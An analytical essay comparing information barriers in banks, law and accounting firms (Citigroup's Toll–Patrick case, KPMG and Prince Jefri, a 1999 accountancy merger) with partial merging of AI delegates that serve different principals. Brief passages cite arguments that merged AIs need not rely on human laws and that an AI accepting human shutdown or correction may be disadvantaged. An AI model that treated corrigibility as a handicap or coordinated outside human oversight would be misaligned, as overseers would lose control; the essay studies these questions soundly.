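# Information barriers inside merged firms as a precedent for partial merging of AI agents

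## What is an information barrier, and what would it mean for AI delegates to merge in part?

An information barrier is a combination of rules, physical separation and access controls that keeps information in one part of an organisation from reaching another. An older name, still common in law reports, is "Chinese wall". Banks, law firms, accounting firms and newly merged companies use barriers because they combine their operations while serving clients whose interests clash. Writers on AI have raised a similar problem. AI agents that each act for a different person might gain a great deal by combining into one, but it is unclear whether they would have to share everything they know to do so. Nobody seems to have worked through the comparison in full. There is plenty of law and history on barriers in firms, but applying it to AI agents is mostly inference.

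### A bank on both sides of a takeover

The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Citigroup Global Markets Australia Pty Limited* (2007) illustrates the problem. In August 2005 the Australian company Toll Holdings hired Citigroup to advise on a takeover bid for Patrick Corporation. Toll announced the bid on Monday 22 August. The Friday before, Andrew Manchee, a Citigroup trader whose job was to trade shares with the bank's own money, bought more than a million Patrick shares at a little over six Australian dollars each. So one part of the bank was helping Toll buy Patrick while another was buying Patrick shares for the bank itself. Such buying can push up the price a bidder has to pay.

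Manchee did not know about the Toll job. Citigroup ran a barrier between its "private side", where takeover advisers and others handled clients' secrets, and its "public side", where the traders worked. That afternoon a private-side banner noticed the buying and rang Malcolm Sinclair, the head of equities. Sinclair ran a public-side division but sat on the private side, so he could see both. Compliance staff call this an above-the-wall function. He asked Manchee's boss, Paul Darwell, to tell him who was buying Patrick shares, and said "we may have a problem". Darwell did not ask what the problem was, because the answer might have left him unable to do his job. He invited Manchee outside for a cigarette and told him to buy no more. Manchee then sold 192,352 of the shares before the market closed.

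No one had mentioned Toll, but a trader who gets an unexplained order to stop buying one share, on a day when the market is full of takeover rumours about it, can guess why. Manchee told investigators that he "probably assumed" the order had to do with the rumours, though he later seemed to take this back, and the judge found that he had not concluded that Citigroup was working for Toll. Even so, such an order can reveal protected information, so a useful definition of a leak has to cover any flow of protected information across a barrier, deliberate or not, including what people can infer from conduct.

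### The duties that collide

A client is a person or company that a firm has agreed to act for. *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (Poser, 1988) defines a conflict of interest as a situation where a person's self-interest may conflict with a duty he owes to someone else, or where he owes duties to two people and those duties may conflict. The conflict between Citigroup's trading profit and Toll's wish for a cheap takeover is an example of the first kind.

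A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act in another's interests rather than his own, and he is bound by a duty of loyalty. He may not profit from the position, put himself where his duty and his interests might conflict, or act for a third party without the client's informed consent. The narrower duty of confidence obliges the firm to keep a client's secrets and not to use them for other purposes.

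Imputation is the legal rule that treats a firm as knowing whatever any of its members knows. A company has no mind of its own, so it can count as knowing something only where a legal rule provides for it, as Mackie explains in *Corporate Groups Common Officers and the Relevance of Capacity*. *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall* (Varn, 1984) shows how imputation makes a firm's duties impossible to reconcile. A firm that both advises companies and sells shares to the public must keep its corporate clients' secrets. It must not trade on material non-public information (information not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important) or pass it to favoured customers. But it must also tell its share-buying customers everything material that it knows about what they are buying, and under imputation that includes anything material its advisers have learned in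 confidence.

Suppose the advisers learn that a corporate client is about to report a large loss, and a customer of the same firm asks a broker whether to buy the client's shares. If the firm warns the customer, it betrays the client and tips off an investor, but if it keeps quiet, it fails the customer, because the law treats the firm as knowing about the loss even when the broker doesn't. In *Slade v. Shearson, Hammill & Co* (1974), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, was asked whether a firm with secret bad news about a banking client may keep selling that client's shares based on public information it knows to be false. The judges sent the case back to the trial court, and the parties eventually settled.

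A barrier solves this problem for the firm only if the broker is in fact ignorant and the law accepts the broker's ignorance as the firm's. Poser complained that people confused a barrier's use in preventing the misuse of secrets with its use as a legal defence against imputed knowledge. A firm might have the defence without much of the prevention. British law grants the defence expressly. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's rule *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls* (2016), a firm may withhold information across a barrier, and for the purposes of certain conduct rules it is not treated as knowing what the barrier kept from the people doing the work. The firm must take reasonable steps to keep the barrier effective and to monitor it.

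British financial firms combined for commercial reasons, and information barriers were a condition of letting them do so. On 27 October 1986, the day of the "Big Bang", the London Stock Exchange let its member firms act for customers and trade for themselves at the same time. Poser writes that the purpose was to encourage British conglomerates that could compete abroad. A new financial services law followed on 7 November and relied on barriers to deal with the conflicts inside the new firms.

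A barrier does much less for loyalty. The Federal Court of Australia stressed that barriers manage conflicts which continue to exist. Citigroup, Toll's adviser, still had a financial interest as a firm in Toll's target, however little its trader knew. Its contract protected it on this point, because Toll had hired it "as an independent contractor and not in any other capacity including as a fiduciary". The judge thought that the dealings before the contract would otherwise have pointed strongly towards a fiduciary relationship, but the clause ruled one out, so the regulator's conflict claims failed. The barrier helped Citigroup only as a defence to one of two insider-trading claims.

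Other professions and writers set different limits on what a barrier can permit. The law firm McGuireWoods, in a worked problem on American legal ethics, explains that without consent no lawyer in a firm may take a matter against any of the firm's current clients, even if the matter is unrelated to the firm's work for that client. Varn accepted barriers for most of a securities firm's business but made an exception for trading on the firm's own account, where he thought the whole firm should count as knowing what any department knew. In his view, Citigroup should not have traded Patrick shares at all. That rule seems better for the client, though costly for the bank.

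### Delegates, and the choice between trading and merging

A delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person or client, its principal. To say what it would mean for delegates to merge, theorists usually give each of them a utility function, a rule that assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A compromise objective is a weighted combination of these. For two members it is

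w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the members' utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ settle how much each member counts.

Wei Dai (2008) considered two ordinary corporations that want to cooperate in a mailing-list post titled *trade or merge?*. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, which are the losses and supervision expenses that arise because managers and staff don't automatically want what the owners want. For corporations, either option can be better.

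Dai thought that AIs would lean heavily towards merging. By this he meant, roughly, a full merger, in which two AIs build a third that tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The original AIs have to check only once, while building the new agent, that it will pursue the agreed objective. After that nobody has to supervise it, so there are no perpetual agency costs. Dai also thought this check would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, since the original AIs can watch the new agent being made. If he was right, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

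He returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans should not count on being protected by those laws. An AI that lets a human shut it down or change it also seems unable to merge with one that does not, which might put the first AI at a disadvantage. The Alignment Forum page *values handshakes* describes superintelligences that would set the weights in proportion to each side's strength or its chance of winning a war.

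AIs may not have explicit utility functions to average. A neural network's values may be spread through it in a form that nobody can write down. Dai has replied that self-improving AIs would probably end up with a stable, explicit statement of their values, and that even without one they could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. The second part of this reply seems right, since people set up institutions based on compromises without writing down a utility function. But it weakens Dai's original argument that merging would keep agency costs low, which relied on the founders being able to check the new agent against an agreed function. Without one, it is much less clear what they would check, and some of the agency costs may return.

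Another difficulty arises when the members hold different beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied one agent that serves several principals and sought a Pareto-optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one principal without making it worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi had proved that when the principals share the same beliefs, maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities is sufficient. Critch and Russell showed that this method is not sufficient when the principals' beliefs differ.

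In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities cannot follow that policy, because once it sees the cake, the colour makes no difference to either utility function. The robot has to shift the weights towards whoever predicted the colour better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out red, the weights become nine to one in Alice's favour, and she gets the whole cake.

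The bet is attractive only because each side knows what the other believes. Critch and Russell make the critical assumption, as they call it, that the principals have common knowledge of one another's beliefs when they create the agent. They do not discuss information barriers, but their assumption implies that withholding information can deprive a coalition of some of the gains that made it worth forming. If Bob suspects that Alice has already looked in the bakery and is not telling him what she saw, he should hesitate to accept the deal.

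### Goals, operations and information

In one step, Dai's merger puts the members' goals into the compromise objective and transfers their operations (assets, work and decision-making) and information to a single agent. Human institutions often merge some of these without the others.

| Arrangement | Goals | Operations | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies that trade | Apart | Apart | Apart, except what the deal needs |
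| Bank with a barrier | One firm's profit, with separate duties to clients | Largely together | Partly apart |
| Two clients who share a lawyer | Apart, with some overlap | One lawyer for both | Generally together |
| Full merger of AIs | Together | Together | Together |

In a partial merger, delegates share some operations or goals while some principals' information stays behind a barrier. The bank is the nearest human example, though even there the goals are not entirely separate. Citigroup's advisers had a strong reason to want what Toll wanted, because the bank stood to earn a success fee of between 10 and 18 million Australian dollars on the takeover.

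Dai came close to describing a partial merger. He suggested that minds that cannot physically merge could each modify themselves to pursue the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party verifying the change. They would share a goal but remain separate agents, and the proposal does not require them to pool what they know. Dai did not pursue this point and had little reason to for his purposes, because an AI that has handed its goals and assets to a successor no longer needs to keep secrets.

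A delegate's principal still has separate interests after the merger, such as a job, a bank account and perhaps a lawsuit, and may have told the delegate things that other members of the coalition would want to know. Suppose one principal is selling a flat and would accept 300,000 if pressed, and another member's principal wants to buy it. A merged agent that knows both principals' limits will set whatever price maximizes the weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the seller loses the chance to hold out for more. If the weights depend on bargaining strength, a delegate that reveals its principal's weak position before the members fix the weights may also get a smaller weight.

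The coalition might also end after its members have shared secrets. Lawyers face a similar problem with joint clients, two people who hire one lawyer for the same matter. According to the American legal text *Chapter 5 Joint Clients*, the ethics rules advise lawyers to warn such clients that there can generally be no secrets between them. If the two become direct opponents, the lawyer usually has to stop acting for both, unless they have consented to carry on. Each client still knows what the other said while they were on the same side. Members of a coalition that breaks up would have the same problem, because they can't return secrets the way they can divide money. An AI might in principle delete a secret, but its former partners would need some way to confirm that it had done so and that it had not already acted on what it knew.

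### Using firms as evidence about agents that do not yet exist

No delegates have yet merged in Dai's sense, so firms are the closest thing to field evidence on partial merging. They are quite good evidence of what outsiders demand before trusting a barrier, because judges and regulators have had to decide that many times, with money at stake on both sides. Firms are also evidence that information can leak in some ways that have little to do with human weakness. Any competent trader, human or software, could have learned something from Darwell's order. Sinclair's position is another example, because whoever supervises both sides of a barrier has to act on what he sees, and others can watch him do it.

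Firms are a poor guide to how often delegates would leak, because a leak rate measured on bankers could be too high or too low for delegates. An Australian judge quoted by the Citigroup court warned that colleagues in daily contact can give things away without speaking, through their expressions or even by avoiding someone they usually see. Delegates have no facial expressions to reveal what they know. But a careless operator could load two principals' files into one agent's memory, whereas a bank can't combine two employees' memories.

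Figures on how well barriers work among humans would be unreliable, because a leak that nobody notices never reaches a court. Poser studied American and British securities firms in 1988 and thought the evidence that barriers worked was too thin to justify a legal defence. He suspected that at some firms the barrier was a "convenient fiction". The example of banks is least informative about goals. Toll never agreed to let Citigroup trade off Toll's interests against those of other clients for the good of the group, but an agent with a compromise objective would have to make that kind of trade-off. Bankers' conduct cannot settle whether such an agent would avoid using useful information held behind a barrier.

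## How does a bank keep one client's information from the rest of the bank?

Large banks expect to serve clients with conflicting interests, and they write this into their contracts. In the engagement letter for the Patrick bid, which the Federal Court of Australia quoted, Citigroup warned Toll that it might also be working for parties whose interests conflicted with Toll's. It promised not to use Toll's confidential information for anyone else, or other customers' information for Toll. So a client protected by a barrier also gives up the benefit of what the rest of the bank knows. Citigroup's standard terms for share dealing also allowed the bank to take the other side of a customer's trade, and to hold price-sensitive information that its barrier hid from the staff handling the order.

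Poser listed sixteen conflicts of interest in a firm that combines a commercial bank with broking, fund management, trading, underwriting (selling new shares and bonds for companies) and takeover advice. He called them only a few of the more obvious ones. In one, the bank lends to the target of a hostile takeover while its advisers work for the bidder.

### From a defence to a duty

According to *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024), American brokers once had a duty to their customers to use everything they knew, including inside information. A 1961 ruling reversed this by requiring a firm with material non-public information either to publish it or to take no action related to it. Lawyers call this rule "disclose or abstain".

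This was awkward for firms with several businesses, and judges had little sympathy. In *Black v. Shearson, Hammill* (1968), a broker had sold customers the bonds of a failing company while a partner in the broker's parent firm sat on the company's board. The partner's duty to keep the company's secrets conflicted with the broker's duty to look after its customers. The court upheld awards of $25,000 each to two of the customers. It held that a firm should avoid such a conflict in advance or end it when it appears, rather than weigh the duties against each other.

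Barriers let firms keep both businesses. In 1968, Merrill Lynch settled charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that it had passed a corporate client's bad news to favoured customers. It agreed to keep its underwriters' information away from the rest of the firm. Lee and colleagues treat 1968 as the start of a general safe harbour, in which a firm with a strict enough barrier escaped liability. But Poser wrote that the SEC had encouraged barriers since the 1960s as a precaution, and that American firms had only recently been able to use them as a legal defence, and only under a single rule about trading ahead of takeover bids. Poser is probably more reliable here, since he was describing rules in force when he wrote.

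Later in 1988, Congress passed what is now section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires brokers and dealers to keep and enforce written procedures reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material non-public information. Lee and colleagues nevertheless describe barriers before 2010 as an optional benefit, and say that lacking them was not in itself an offence. They say the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made barriers an enforced requirement by letting regulators act against a mere risk of wrongdoing, and that a 2018 settlement with Mizuho Securities was the landmark case.

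The contrast looks exaggerated, because the 1988 provision was already worded as a duty. Shearman & Sterling (2012), a law firm, also noted that the SEC had brought significant cases against broker-dealers and imposed substantial fines in recent years. After 2010, the SEC seems to have become more willing to punish a weak barrier when nobody has shown that information leaked.

European law reaches a similar result with a test based on what the traders knew. Under article 9 of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, holding inside information when it trades does not by itself show that a bank used the information. For this rule to apply, the bank must have effective internal arrangements that keep the information from whoever decided on the trade and from anyone who might have influenced the decision. The bank must also not have encouraged the trade.

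### One takeover, step by step

*Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2024) lists the minimum elements of a barrier: written policies, wall-crossing procedures, a restricted list and a watch list. Large banks have much more than these, and Toll's bid for Patrick illustrates what each part does.

Citigroup's bankers were pitching the takeover to Toll by January 2005, seven months before Toll signed the engagement letter. They used code names: Douro for the project, Tawny for Toll and Para for Patrick. Code names help if someone leaves a document on a printer, but the bank also has to know what confidential information it holds. At many firms, bankers report a new deal to a "control room", a group in the compliance department that runs the barrier. Pinedo explains in *Good Walls, Better Compliance* that the control room uses what the bankers tell it to judge whether the information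 is material.

If it is, the control room puts the company on a watch list. Lee and colleagues use that name for a list of shares that employees may not trade, but at Citigroup, compliance staff used the watch list only to know what to monitor. Traders kept trading as before, and compliance staff looked for trades that someone might have based on the secret. The bank hoped that staff who knew about the monitoring and the penalties would keep quiet.

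A restricted list imposed actual bans. On 11 August, Citigroup's compliance staff told Mark Bartels, the banker who later noticed the trading in Patrick, that the bank would stop trading Patrick shares for itself once Toll announced its bid. From then on, its brokers could not recommend the shares or call customers to ask for orders, though they could take orders from customers who called unprompted. Staff could not trade the shares at all.

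None of this applied before the announcement. Peter Monaci, the regional head of compliance, explained that adding a company to the list earlier could signal that the bank was working on a confidential deal. The bank therefore left its own traders free to buy Patrick shares when the secret was most valuable, and relied on them not knowing it.

Banks keep a client's information from other staff by separating people and files. Lee and colleagues describe separate offices, entrances and lifts, with opaque and soundproof partitions where two walled-off units share a floor. Banks also limit who can open a database or use a key card to enter a room.

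Sometimes the private side needs help from someone on the public side, such as a research analyst, and the bank has to arrange a wall-crossing. At Citigroup, private-side staff had to get clearance from the legal or compliance department before discussing non-public information with anyone on the public side. People who cross can't trade the affected shares, so a bank that wall-crosses too many people will soon have nobody left to trade them. This restriction is why Paul Darwell, the trading manager, had avoided asking what the problem with Patrick was.

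Executives above the wall are harder to deal with. Lee and colleagues list two typical controls. The bank records each time such an executive receives material non-public information, and the executive stays out of any related business. Malcolm Sinclair, Citigroup's head of equities, had known the planned date of the bid since 15 August. Strict recusal would have stopped him from discussing Patrick shares with Darwell. But someone who knew about the bid had to decide whether the buying was a problem, and an executive who stays out of a matter probably cannot also supervise it.

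Banks also use surveillance to try to catch leaks that these controls miss. They keep employees' business messages, review those that contain material non-public information, and compare trades with the watch list. A suspicious trade alone proves little, since the trader can usually cite a chart or a rumour as the reason for it. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, attributes the failure of barriers partly to this difficulty of proof. He proposes statistical tests of whether a bank's trading profits are too high for skill or luck to explain.

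Finally, employees change jobs. A banker who moves to a trading desk still knows the secrets from the old job, so banks impose a cooling-off period before the new one starts. This works for takeovers because the secret is useful only for a short time. Knowing about Toll's bid was worth nothing once Toll had announced it. A cooling-off period would work less well for a secret that stays useful for years, such as how much a client will pay if pressed hard.

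### What the examiners found in 2012

On 27 September 2012 the SEC's staff published a report on the barriers at 19 broker-dealers, including six of the largest in the country. Broker-dealers trade securities both for customers and for themselves. Shearman & Sterling, a law firm, called the report the SEC's first comprehensive statement on these controls in more than two decades. Examiners from the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, checked whether each firm complied with section 15(g) and, as the law firm Proskauer notes, whether it had adapted its controls to new businesses and technologies.

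The SEC (2012) listed informal contact first in its summary of concerns. Groups with material non-public information had a significant amount of undocumented interaction with sales and trading staff, inside and outside the firm, who might profit from that information. This is a basic weakness because wall-crossing procedures do not address unreported conversations.

The examiners also found gaps in the controls on executives above the wall. At some firms, a senior executive could receive secrets from one unit while overseeing another that might profit from them, with little or no restriction or monitoring. Some firms seem to have watched these executives less closely than their ordinary traders, even though the executives are best placed to misuse a secret without anyone else breaking a rule.

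Other weaknesses involved the control room, which can monitor only the deals it is told about. Pinedo reports that bankers sometimes told it about deals late, and that some firms gave bankers too little guidance on when to report them. Some firms would not put a deal on a monitoring list until the client had formally hired them. Under that policy, a bank in Citigroup's position could have known Toll's plans for seven months without checking anyone's trades in Patrick shares.

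Bankers could also agree by email or telephone to keep information confidential. None of the firms told the examiners that it could detect such a promise if the banker did not report it. This is one of the few findings that covers every firm. Most of the others use "some" or "often", so they do not show how common a weakness was.

The firms also shared confidential information with outsiders through approved channels. A bank planning a share sale may first sound out large investors. Most of the firms logged these contacts, but some relied only on the investor's spoken promise to keep the information confidential. Firms also shared documents through virtual data rooms, which are password-protected websites, but had no formal procedure for removing access for investors who dropped out of the deal or for closing the room once the deal was done.

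The examiners viewed several practices more favorably. Some firms tailored their trading checks to the type of secret, which makes sense because the profitable trade depends on the secret. For example, if a listed company is about to sell new shares privately to a few investors, someone who knows might bet that the share price will fall. Some firms looked for such bets placed shortly before the announcement.

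Some firms had also expanded their checks beyond shares to credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, and to loans, bond options and funds that contained the company's shares. If a firm monitors only share trades, a trader with confidential information can use these other instruments to profit from it.

Several practices the SEC praised relied on computers. Firms recorded which employees had opened confidential files, and checked that only authorised people could use the key cards and networks for sensitive areas. Pinedo says the staff also looked favourably on systems that notify the control room automatically. Such measures don't depend on a banker remembering to tell compliance, and they are the easiest to apply to AI delegates, whose operators could log every file a delegate opens. The equivalent of the informal conversations is less clear. Delegates that exchange messages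 all day while sharing work may have many of them, and a log would help only if someone could tell which messages revealed confidential information.

The report contains little about how much information leaked, because the staff were assessing controls. Estimates of leakage have to come from studies of trading. The report was also not a legal finding against any firm. It is still better evidence than a collection of scandals would be, because the examiners did not look only at firms that had been caught doing something wrong.

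### How an order to stop can reveal a deal

A barrier creates a problem when someone has to act on the information it protects. Citigroup could have prevented the purchase of Patrick shares by telling its traders in advance not to buy them, but the ban could have been as much of a hint as Darwell's order.

How much a trader learns depends on how often such orders come for other reasons. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 5% chance that the bank is secretly advising on a bid for a certain company. If it is, there is a 90% chance that someone will tell the trader to stop buying the shares. If it isn't, there is a 2% chance of the same order, perhaps because the trader has taken too much risk. After the order arrives, the trader should put the chance of a secret deal at

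(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 70%.

If managers gave the order for ordinary reasons 30% of the time, the same calculation would give about 14%, so traders who were used to hearing the order would learn much less from it.

At Citigroup, the ordinary reason was risk. Darwell, Manchee's risk manager, asked him why he was buying so aggressively. Manchee testified that he took this as a worry about the size of his position, which by then had cost about seven million Australian dollars. Sinclair and Monaci prepared an innocent explanation for Darwell too. When Sinclair proposed calling him in, Monaci objected that Darwell was on the public side. They decided to tell him that surveillance had picked up the trading and that the bank expected a query from the stock exchange. Monaci did expect a regulator to ask, so the explanation was true, but it left out the reason for their concern.

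An analyst's silence can also be a signal. On 18 August, Patrick warned that its profits would fall, and Citigroup's well-regarded transport analyst, Jason Smith, published nothing about it. A witness from the stock exchange later treated the missing report as a clue to the jump in Patrick's share price the next day. The judge thought it was a clue only with hindsight. The judge may be right about a single missing report, but if an analyst fell silent before every deal, investors would soon notice.

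A permanent ban on trading avoids the problem, because it applies whether or not the bank has a secret. The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, is fairly close to such a ban. Lee and colleagues describe it as stopping banking groups from making short-term bets with their own capital, with broad exemptions. Its main aim was financial stability, but Tuch expected it to also reduce the harm from leaking barriers. A permanent ban also stops the bank from making profitable trades that would have hurt no client.

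A coalition of delegates would face the same choice, though this is an inference from banks. If a supervising agent that can see two principals' files tells one delegate to drop a negotiation, the delegate may be able to work out why. The coalition could instead fix its restrictions in advance, or tell delegates to drop some negotiations at random so that a real order stands out less. Random orders would waste some good opportunities, but they might be more practical for software than for a trading floor, where people's bonuses depend on their trades.

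### What the court decided about Citigroup

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) made two claims of insider trading. One covered all of Citigroup's trading in Patrick shares that Friday. Australian law treats a company as knowing what its officers (roughly, its senior managers) know. The chief executive, Sinclair and Bartels all knew before trading opened that Toll was likely to bid on the Monday. The bank therefore held inside information while Manchee was buying, and it needed the barrier as a defence.

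The defence could succeed only if Manchee decided to trade without having the information, and nobody who had it passed it to him or advised him on the trade. Darwell had advised him to stop buying, but the judge found that Darwell did not know about the deal either. Citigroup also had to show that it had arrangements which "could reasonably be expected to ensure" that the information did not reach Manchee.

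The judge looked for arrangements that included separate departments, regular training, strict and recorded procedures for wall-crossing, monitoring by compliance staff, and penalties for breaches, and he found that Citigroup had them all. ASIC objected that the bank should have wall-crossed its own traders before the announcement, as it could with analysts. The judge replied that this, too, risked sending the market a signal.

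The judge accepted the defence even though Citigroup had apparently not followed its own procedures. If Sinclair's remark to Darwell counted as material non-public information, Sinclair should have cleared it with compliance first, and he had not. The judge declined to criticise Sinclair, reasoning that no written procedure could cover every conceivable risk and that the law did not demand "absolute perfection".

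This is weaker support for Citigroup's barrier than it may appear, because ASIC called no evidence on what other banks did and did not challenge Monaci on whether the arrangements were adequate. The bank's solicitors drafted Monaci's 83-page statement, which he then adopted, and the judge remarked that it would have been more convincing if he had worked on it himself. The case is a good guide to what the law requires of a barrier, but it provides little evidence of how well this one worked on an ordinary day. The judge thought that Manchee stayed ignorant on the Friday in question mainly because Darwell was discreet.

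ASIC's other claim concerned only the shares that Manchee sold after the talk on the pavement. ASIC alleged that he had worked out from Darwell's order that Citigroup was acting for Toll. The claim failed partly because Manchee was one of five traders on his desk and not an officer, so even a correct guess would not have counted as the bank's knowledge.

The judge also had two reasons for finding that Manchee had made no such guess. ASIC's lawyers never asked him directly whether he had supposed that the bank was acting for Toll. He had also sold shares, whereas a trader who expected a bid would have kept them or bought more. He sold at between 6.20 and 6.45 Australian dollars a share, and Patrick opened at 7.15 on Monday, so the bank missed a further gain of between 135,000 and 183,000 dollars.

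The selling is good evidence that he wasn't trying to profit from a secret. It is weaker evidence that he had guessed nothing, because a trader who suspected that his own bank was working on a deal involving the shares might also sell some.

The judge ruled that what a person infers from someone else's words or conduct can be inside information, rejecting Citigroup's argument that a thought in a trader's head could not be "information" unless someone had communicated it to him. A senior manager could therefore make the bank liable by drawing the right conclusion from an unexplained order and then buying shares for the bank, even if nobody had told him about the deal.

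## When do courts let a law or accounting firm hold both sides' secrets?

The court accepted Citigroup's barrier because Australian law required only arrangements that could reasonably be expected to work. English judges set a stricter standard for law firms and for accountants who help clients with lawsuits. These firms usually rely on an ethical screen, a barrier around named people for one matter. A former client who doesn't trust the screen can ask a court for an injunction ordering the firm not to act for the other side.

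### The prince's accountants

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998). KPMG, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited the Brunei Investment Agency since 1983. The agency looked after the Brunei government's reserves, and Prince Jefri, the Sultan's youngest brother, chaired it for many years. Between 1996 and 1998 KPMG also worked for the prince personally, mostly on a large lawsuit. Its forensic accountants, who investigate finances for use in legal disputes, interviewed witnesses and prepared ideas for cross-examination. They learned what the prince owned, where it was and through which companies he held it. KPMG had 168 people work for him and earned about £4.6 million.

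The prince then fell out of favour with the Sultan. KPMG had finished its work for him by the middle of May 1998. In July the agency asked it to trace large sums that had left the agency's funds, some possibly for the prince's own use. KPMG agreed without telling him, although it knew where he kept his assets and the new job involved looking for them. About 50 people worked on the job, including 11 who had previously worked for the prince.

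KPMG took many precautions. It kept anyone who had the prince's secrets off the new team, and maintained that none of the 11 had any. Most of the work was done in Brunei, and the London staff used a room with restricted access, in a different building from the forensic department. The new team had its own file servers. KPMG's solicitors held the papers from the earlier job, and the firm deleted its electronic copies. The solicitors also interviewed everyone on the new team, and they swore that they had no confidential information from the prince. Of the people who had worked for him, 146 confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. The solicitors could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

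The trial judge granted an injunction in September. Accountancy Age's *KPMG loses High Court fight* reports that he thought KPMG had taken all the steps one would expect, but that some staff would inevitably remember confidential details and informal conversations were bound to occur. The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored it even though nobody had shown that any information had leaked.

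Lord Hope, one of the five judges, explained why the prince did not need to show it. After a leak it may be very difficult to prove how the information got out, who passed it on and what harm it did, but the firm is free to turn the new client away. He could have added that the firm holds nearly all the evidence about its barrier, which is another good reason to make it prove that the barrier works.

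Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, set a two-step test, quoted in the case digest *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*. The former client must first show that the firm has confidential information that he has not agreed to have disclosed, and that it may be relevant to a new matter in which another client's interests may be opposed to his. The firm must then satisfy the court that there is no real risk of disclosure. A "fanciful or theoretical" risk does not count, but a real risk need not be substantial. Lord Millett adapted the test from a Canadian judgment, which would let a firm act if it had taken "all reasonable measures" to prevent disclosure. He replaced "all reasonable" with "effective", so a firm can lose even if it has taken every reasonable measure.

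KPMG lost more because of how it organised its staff than because of its physical and computer security. It had set up the barrier for a single job within one department, and both teams were large groups with changing members who were used to working with each other. Lord Millett contrasted this with the financial industry, where he said good practice requires established arrangements, according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999).

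KPMG's barrier, which included separate buildings and deleted files, nevertheless looks at least as strong as Citigroup's. The results differed mainly because the courts required Citigroup to account for what one trader had known on one day, but required KPMG to rule out a future slip by any of well over a hundred people.

The strict test burdened the agency, which had done nothing to create the problem. KPMG had already spent more than 7,500 hours on work for it that summer. The agency complained about the disruption and was reluctant to let more people see its secrets, and KPMG said that only a few firms could do such a large investigation. The injunction still let KPMG remain the agency's auditor.

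### A merger with the client's opponent

About three months after Lord Millett gave his reasons, an English High Court judge had to apply them to a merger in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). The case is probably the closest legal precedent for a partial merger of delegates, because two organisations on opposite sides of a dispute wanted to merge.

The clients were "Names", people who back insurance policies at the Lloyd's market in London with their own money. Their syndicate had lost heavily, and 659 of them were suing its auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster (PKF), for negligence. They also accused PKF of deliberate or reckless wrongdoing. They hired Frank Attwood, a well-known forensic accountant at another firm, Robson Rhodes, to help build the case. He and his colleagues commented on the Names' legal arguments, suggested amendments and attended meetings about the claim's weak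 points.

On 8 March 1999, Attwood rang Nigel Young, one of the Names, to warn him that the next day's press would report Robson Rhodes's plan to merge with PKF. If the merger went ahead, Robson Rhodes would have to stop helping the Names. Attwood had known about the talks since January. The Names asked the firms to wait until after the trial, which was 12 to 18 months away. When the firms refused, the Names sued to stop the merger.

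Part of the Names' claim was about loyalty. Mr Justice Laddie found that Robson Rhodes had agreed to help the Names until the end of their lawsuit and was breaking that agreement. But he would not block the merger to force the firm back to work, because if Attwood now hesitated to accuse PKF of dishonesty, the Names could never be sure whether he doubted the evidence or just did not want to insult his future partners. The judge left them to claim money for their loss, which he accepted was "of small comfort".

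The rest of the claim was about secrets. Young pointed out that because Attwood's team knew so much, "even an innocent answer, or a silence" could help PKF. The firms offered undertakings, which are promises a court can enforce. The Names' barrister said these were not enough. He wanted no contact, direct or indirect, social or professional, between Attwood's team and anyone at PKF connected to the case. If the firms could not arrange that, he said, the merger had to stop.

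The firms' barrister replied that the case was nothing like KPMG. Only a handful of people knew the Names' secrets, and the job had earned Robson Rhodes only about £67,000. He challenged the other side to describe how a harmful accidental leak could happen. Laddie thought the challenge unfair, since nobody can tell in advance how mistakes will be made. He wanted arrangements under which a mistake would do no extra damage, and he thought damaging mistakes were likely where people worked together regularly. He therefore let the merger proceed only on stricter terms than the firms had offered.

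| Subject | What the firms offered | What the final undertakings required |
|---|---|---|
| Attwood and two colleagues | To work in separate departments from anyone working on the lawsuits | To work in separate premises from everyone involved in the audits or the lawsuits, with no professional contact until judgment |
| People on PKF's side | No list | PKF to do its best to identify past and present staff involved; the merged firm to identify anyone it planned to involve |
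| Paper files | Held by Robson Rhodes's solicitors; the three could see them for limited purposes | Held by the same solicitors; nobody could see them without the consent of the Names' solicitors |
| Electronic files | Deleted, except for one set of floppy disks at the solicitors and some backups still to be found | Deleted, including backups, except for the disks, which nobody could use without the same consent |
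| Checking | The Names could send in an independent computer auditor | The same, with Robson Rhodes paying if the auditor found a breach |

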